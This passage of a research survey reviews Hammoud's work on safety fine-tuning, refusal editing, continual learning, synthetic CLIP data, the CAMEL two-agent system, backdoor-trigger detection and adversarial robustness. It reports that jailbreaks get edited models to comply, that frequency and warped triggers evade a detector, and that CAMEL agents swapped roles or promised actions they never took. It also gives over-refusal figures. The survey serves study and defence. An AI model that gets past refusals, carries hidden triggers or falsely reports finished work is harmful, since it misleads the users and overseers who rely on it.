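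The gap between MagMax and DER suggests that protecting refusals during training works better than repairing them afterwards by merging. The gap is weaker evidence against safety-aware merging, which the team did not include in the comparison. Unlike MagMax, safety-aware merging uses safety data to choose how much of each model to keep. DER also has to run while the expert is learning, so someone who downloads finished experts cannot use it.

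### Strengthening refusals without training

A different approach may help when none of the available models is safe enough. In *Turning the Spell Around*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) introduce Rank-One Safety Injection, which makes a small permanent change to a model's weights without fine-tuning. The team runs the model on 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests and calculates the average difference in its internal activity between the two groups. This difference gives a direction associated with refusal, and the edit pushes the model's activity further in that direction.

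The method's best result was on Dolphin3.0-Llama3.1-8B, an uncensored model that already refused 65.8% of harmful requests. Its refusal rate rose to 100%, and it still complied with all 512 harmless requests. Refusal rates for three other uncensored models rose to between 46.0% and 92.0%.

These gains depended on an extra step. While measuring the refusal direction, the team gave the uncensored models written instructions to reject harmful requests, then removed the instructions for testing. Without this step, the 8B model reached 88.9%, and the other three refused less often than before the edit. The 100% score also applies only to plain requests. When the team used jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals, the edited 8B model still complied with more than 80% of them on two of the tests. Abu Shairah and colleagues therefore recommend using the method alongside other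 defences.

Over-refusal increased more in small models. Qwen2.5-0.5B, with half a billion weights, went from refusing 90.4% of harmful requests to 99.3%, but its compliance with harmless ones fell from 98.6% to 91.4%. In most of the larger models, compliance fell by a percentage point or less. However, the harmless requests were everyday instructions, an easier test than the alarming-sounding prompts in *Unforgotten Safety*, so the true increase in over-refusal could be larger.

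The edit also worked better before fine-tuning than after it. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced a LLaMA-2 assistant's refusal rate from 99.8% to 82.7%. Applying the edit afterwards raised the rate only to 85.5%, while applying it beforehand kept the rate at 98.6%. This suggests strengthening the parent models before a merge instead of repairing the merged model, but the paper reports no experiments on merged models.

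## Hammoud's work on continual learning, synthetic data, agents and robustness

*Unforgotten Safety* uses methods from continual learning, where Hammoud did much of his earlier research. He has also worked on synthetic training data, cooperating language models and attacks on image classifiers. The main papers on these subjects date from 2022 to 2024, and most of the models in them are now old. Two of the papers deal with how a model that has lost something important can still get a high score on a common test, a problem that also affects merging.

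### Continual learning on a fixed computing budget

A photo-sharing service that wants to recognise new landmarks could retrain its model on every photo it has received, but the computation required would grow with the collection. Continual learning updates the existing model instead, at the risk of catastrophic forgetting. Much of the research limits how many old examples the model may keep but not how much computation it may use. Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues (2023), in *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning*, argue that real systems have ample storage but limited computation. At the prices they quote, storing one large benchmark cost at most six cents a month, while a single training run on it cost about $100.

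They therefore kept all the past data and fixed the amount of computation for training. In one test, photos of landmarks arrived in 20 batches, in order of upload date. The baseline, plain replay, trains in the ordinary way on a mixture of old and new examples, and it got 100 training steps after each batch. More elaborate methods had to fit their extra computation within the same limit. Distillation, for example, trains the new model to imitate the outputs of its earlier version. It got only 67 steps because running the earlier version also takes computation.

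Plain replay averaged 35.7% accuracy on the landmarks, against 26.4% for distillation. On two streams of more general images, the difference was only about one point. Choosing old examples by clustering did worse than choosing them at random, and corrections to the network's final layer brought no consistent gain. By the end of the landmark stream, distillation was 11.4 points behind replay with a budget of 40 steps per batch, but only 3.9 points behind with 400. This suggests that distillation lost mainly because it needs more computation.

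Drawing equally from every class, an established method, beat uniform sampling from memory by 2.5 points on one stream, and Prabhu and colleagues then made it part of their baseline. They therefore overstate the result slightly when they write that no traditional method beats uniform sampling.

One of the losing distillation methods uses the same squared-error penalty as Dark Experience Replay, which protected refusals well in *Unforgotten Safety*. The two results are compatible because plain replay in the 2023 tests could draw on all past data, while the later fine-tuning experiments kept only a small store of safety examples. But the 2023 conclusion depends on unlimited storage, so a company that must delete its customers' data cannot rely on it. *Multi-Scale Structural Features for Continual, Comprehensible Visual Recognition* (2026) raises the different objection that replay is close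 to ordinary training, and hardly counts as continual learning, when stored examples dominate every update.

Later work has mostly confirmed that computing requirements matter. In *Real-Time Evaluation in Online Continual Learning* (2023), which Hammoud co-authored, new data kept arriving while the model trained, so slow methods missed examples. Simple replay again beat every other method. But replay can also slow training. In *Forget Forgetting* (2025), fine-tuning a language model on eight tasks took roughly 140 minutes and gave an average score of 0.35. Adding replay raised the time to between 315 and 450 minutes, for scores between 0.33 and 0.40.

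A fixed number of replay steps can also leave very few for safety. In *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a language model learned five domains in turn, and the earlier domains shared seven replay steps at each stage. Over the whole run, logic, which came first, received 16 steps, while safety, which came fourth, received one. Giving each earlier domain seven steps of its own raised the final average on nine benchmarks by 1.63 points, to 50.76, but required 42 more steps.

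### Measuring how quickly a model adapts

In online continual learning, a model predicts the label of each new example, then receives the correct label and trains on it. Online accuracy is the share of these predictions that are right. Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) showed in *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning* that a program can achieve high online accuracy without using the images.

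Suppose people upload photos in runs of ten, with ten of the Eiffel Tower, then ten of Big Ben, then ten of the Colosseum. A program that always repeats the last label gets nine out of ten right. If it has to label the photo ten places ahead, it gets none right, because that photo always belongs to the next run.

Real streams have the same weakness. The landmark stream contains 10,788 classes, so random guessing would be right about 0.01% of the time, but repeating the last label was right 50% of the time. Hammoud and colleagues built OverAdapt, a neural network that trains only its final layer and only on the most recent photos. It reached 82% online accuracy, more than 30 points above the best existing method they tested, but at the end of the stream it correctly labeled only 5% of test photos from the whole period.

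Their alternative, near-future accuracy, tests the model a little further ahead:

near-future accuracy = share of steps t at which the model, trained on examples up to t, correctly labels example t + 1 + S

Setting the gap S to 0 gives online accuracy. The team increases S only until repeating recent labels works no better than chance, so that the test photos stay as close as possible to the current data. The required gap was 256 photos for the landmark stream and 16,384 for a stream of 39 million photos labelled by location.

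With the gap in place, OverAdapt's score on the landmarks fell by about 70 points. Networks that trained on random selections of past photos scored about the same as before. When models had more time to train, the best method reached 38% near-future accuracy on the landmarks and 77% accuracy on old photos. Hammoud and colleagues conclude that retaining what it learned from old data helps a model adapt to new data, although researchers often assume that the two goals conflict.

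A large gap makes the measure less suitable for very fast changes. A model that adapts immediately to a brief event may get no credit if the event is over 16,384 photos later. Runs of repeated labels can also be useful in a real service, even though a model can exploit them without being able to recognise images.

The survey *Recent Advances of Foundation Language Models-based Continual Learning* (2024) lists near-future accuracy among the metrics for online learning. But *From Generic to Dedicated* (2026) does not include it among the five metrics it adopts, which it describes as common in the field. One of those metrics tests the model on each task immediately after it has learned that task, which works only if the stream divides neatly into tasks.

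The experiments on fixed budgets and near-future accuracy rely on correct labels that arrive with the data. Hammoud's dissertation also covers a setting without such labels. According to KAUST, its "name-only" method learns new classes from their names and uncurated web material, which reduces the need for manual labelling.

### Training on generated images and captions

A CLIP model learns to match images with captions by training two networks, one for images and one for text, until a picture and its caption have similar numerical representations. Developers usually collect captioned images from the web, but the captions may be poor and the images may be illegal or under copyright. In *SynthCLIP*, Hammoud, Itani and colleagues (2024) tested whether generated data could replace web data entirely.

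Their pipeline starts from a list of 500,000 concepts, including "cat" and "love". Mistral-7B-Instruct writes captions of up to 15 words about each concept. A filter then selects a balanced set, so that common concepts do not crowd out rare ones, and Stable Diffusion generates an image for each caption. The long list makes the captions more varied. When the team tried a short list of broad topics instead, most of the captions for "wild animals" were about leopards.

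The table compares the resulting models with one trained on 8.8 million real pairs. The overall difference is an average over five kinds of test. The last column shows how often a model correctly classified pictures from ImageNet, a standard image collection, without training on ImageNet's categories.

| Training pairs | Overall difference from real data | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8.8 million real | – | 33.6% |
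| 3 million synthetic | −36.0% | 9.5% |
| 8.8 million synthetic | −15.0% | 18.5% |
| 10 million synthetic | −12.3% | 20.9% |
| 20 million synthetic | −3.1% | 28.0% |
| 30 million synthetic | +0.2% | 30.5% |

The model trained on synthetic data needed about 3.4 times as many image-caption pairs to match the one trained on real data overall. Even then, it was better at matching pictures with captions but worse at classifying ImageNet images. The real data set was also fairly small. OpenAI's original CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned images, scored 68.6% on the same ImageNet test.

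The generated pictures seem to be a bigger weakness than the captions. Pairing real pictures with generated captions improved several results over the original real pairs, while pairing real captions with generated pictures helped less. Mixing real and synthetic pairs worked better than using either alone. A model trained on 8.8 million real pairs and 11.2 million synthetic ones scored 39.1% on ImageNet.

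Hammoud and colleagues suggest that developers could make training data safer by removing harmful concepts before generating it. A language model flagged 3.15% of their concepts as inappropriate, including "pornography" but also "drunk". They kept the full list in their experiments, so they did not test whether filtering helps. The method would also take a single graphics processor about 313 days. Because both generators were trained on real data, it does not fully escape the copyright problem it is meant to avoid.

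*When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) argues that newer image generators are still unreliable sources of training data, and finds that many have a recognisable visual style that differs from real photos. Detailed and varied captions help, which supports the emphasis on captions in *SynthCLIP*. *RealSyn* (2025) instead builds training pairs from existing documents that mix text and images. A CLIP model trained on 30 million of these pairs did 3.0% better on average across 20 data sets than one trained on the same number of pairs from LAION, a large web collection.

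### Two language models working on one task

In 2023, chat models usually needed a person to guide them through a long task. In *CAMEL* that year, Li, Hammoud and colleagues tried having a second model guide them instead. Hammoud is one of five authors and shares equal credit with Guohao Li and Hani Itani.

A person supplies a rough idea, such as a trading program, and two roles, such as stock trader and Python programmer. A language model first turns the idea into a specific task. Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 then play the roles. The trader gives one instruction at a time, and the programmer answers each with a solution, until the trader signals that the task is finished.

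Before the conversation starts, each copy gets written instructions called a role prompt. The prompts describe the task and both roles, set the message format and forbid the copies from swapping roles. The programmer's prompt also requires it to decline instructions it cannot carry out for physical, legal or moral reasons. For their main collection, the team had the model invent 50 user roles, 50 assistant roles and ten tasks for each combination, which produced 25,000 conversations. They made a separate set to simulate malicious uses.

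To evaluate the method, Li and colleagues asked people to compare the pair's solution to each of 100 tasks with a single answer from GPT-3.5. The pair won 76.3% of the 453 votes and the single answer won 10.4%, with the rest tied. When GPT-4, a stronger OpenAI model, judged instead, the pair won 73.0% of the comparisons and lost 23.0%.

These figures probably exaggerate the benefit of conversation. Before the vote, GPT-4 condensed each conversation into one final solution but did not rewrite the single model's answers, so some of the improvement may come from GPT-4's editing. The pair also used far more computation, with up to 40 messages per task. A fairer test would have let GPT-4 edit both answers and the single model revise its own work. The votes also measure which solution people preferred, which may not be the one that worked.

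The conversations failed in four main ways. Sometimes the assistant started giving orders and the user obeyed. Sometimes the assistant just repeated the instruction, or promised to do something and never did it. Some pairs got stuck thanking each other or saying goodbye, and a few recognised the loop but could not leave it. The team dealt with some of these failures by stopping a conversation when the roles reversed or when the user gave no instruction for three rounds.

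The conversations were also useful as training data. After fine-tuning on all the team's collections, LLaMA-7B, a small Meta model, solved 14.0% of a set of programming problems at the first attempt, up from 10.5%. GPT-3.5 itself solved 69.4%.

### Detecting hidden triggers in images

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a network by tampering with its training. Typically, the attacker adds a pattern called a trigger to some of the training images and changes their labels. The trained network then gives the attacker's chosen label to any image containing the trigger. It still classifies normal images correctly, so an ordinary accuracy test will not reveal the backdoor.

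Some triggers are easy to see, such as a black square in one corner, while others change an image's frequencies. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, in which low frequencies form broad areas of light and dark and high frequencies form fine detail. A small change to a few of these waves can be almost invisible. Hammoud and Ghanem designed an attack of this kind in 2021. *Don't FREAK Out* (Hammoud, Bibi and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to detect such triggers.

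Their detector, FREAK, checks the trained network's input images and does not clean the training data. For each image, it calculates how strongly the network's top score depends on each frequency and marks the 5,000 most influential frequencies. It then measures how far this pattern is from the average for 32 clean images. It uses another 128 clean images to estimate how much this distance normally varies, and flags any image whose distance falls outside that range.

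In the main ImageNet tests, FREAK detected 99.3%, 100% and 90.2% of the images from three frequency attacks and wrongly flagged 1.4% to 5.3% of clean images. The third attack was harder to detect because it changes low frequencies, which the network also uses for clean images. FREAK also detected 96.6% of images with a simple stamped pattern.

It almost completely missed two other attacks, catching 9.1% of images with a trigger blended faintly into the picture and 2.3% of images that the attacker had slightly warped, the latter barely above the false-alarm rate of 2.0%. A defender who does not know what kind of trigger to expect therefore cannot assume that an unflagged image is safe.

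Even at its best, FREAK would raise many false alarms if triggers were rare. Suppose one image in a thousand carries the trigger that FREAK always catches. Out of 100,000 images, it would correctly flag 100 and wrongly flag about 1,390. It could still help choose images to inspect, but blocking everything it flags would mostly block innocent users.

### Robustness in unfamiliar settings

An attacker who cannot tamper with training can still try to fool a finished network by making tiny changes to its input. Adversarial robustness is the ability to give the right answer despite such changes. A distribution shift occurs when the images a network receives in use differ from those it was trained on, for instance when a hospital adopts a model trained on another hospital's scans. In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022)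 studied whether networks remain robust under such a shift.

They used adversarial training, which alters images during training to mislead the network and teaches it to classify them correctly. Each pixel value could change by at most 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. The networks trained on several kinds of images, called domains, and were then tested on one they had never seen. In PACS, for example, a network might train on photos, paintings and cartoons and then be tested on sketches. The table gives accuracy in percent.

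| Data set | Seen domains, under attack | New domain, under attack | New domain, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS (photos and artwork) | 76.0 | 56.7 | 75.3 |
| OfficeHome (everyday objects) | 52.3 | 34.0 | 52.2 |
| VLCS (photo collections) | 58.8 | 47.1 | 69.2 |
| TerraIncognita (wildlife cameras) | 52.9 | 4.0 | 27.5 |
| CAMELYON17 (hospital tissue images) | 83.3 | 61.0 | 91.4 |

Alhamoud and colleagues conclude that robustness carries over to new domains. This is broadly true of four of the data sets, where networks without adversarial training scored below 1% under attack in the new domain, but it describes TerraIncognita poorly. On that data set, the adversarially trained network struggled to recognise animals in a new place even without an attack, and the attack made it fail on about six in seven of the images it had got right, compared with about a quarter on PACS.

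Adversarial training also reduced ordinary accuracy in new domains. It fell from 80.2% to 75.3% on PACS and from 44.1% to 27.5% on TerraIncognita. At the new hospital it fell by only about two points, so the trade-off between robustness and accuracy was much better there.

The team also studied certified robustness, which is a mathematical guarantee that no change below a certain size can alter the answer. Their method, randomized smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of an image and averages the network's predictions. The guarantee covers any change smaller than

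radius = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where σ is the strength of the noise, p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities of the first and second most likely labels, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius is about 0.64. A more confident prediction gives a larger radius. In practice the method estimates the probabilities from a finite number of noisy copies, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong.

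On PACS, the average radius for pixel changes shrank by only about 6% in a new domain. At the new hospital, the loss of certified robustness was about four times as large, although medical scans contain many natural sources of noise. Visual similarity did not predict how much robustness would carry over. By a standard measure, photos were the PACS domain least like the others, but they kept the most certified robustness. A hospital would therefore have to test a model's robustness on its own images, rather than judge it by how closely those images resemble the training images.
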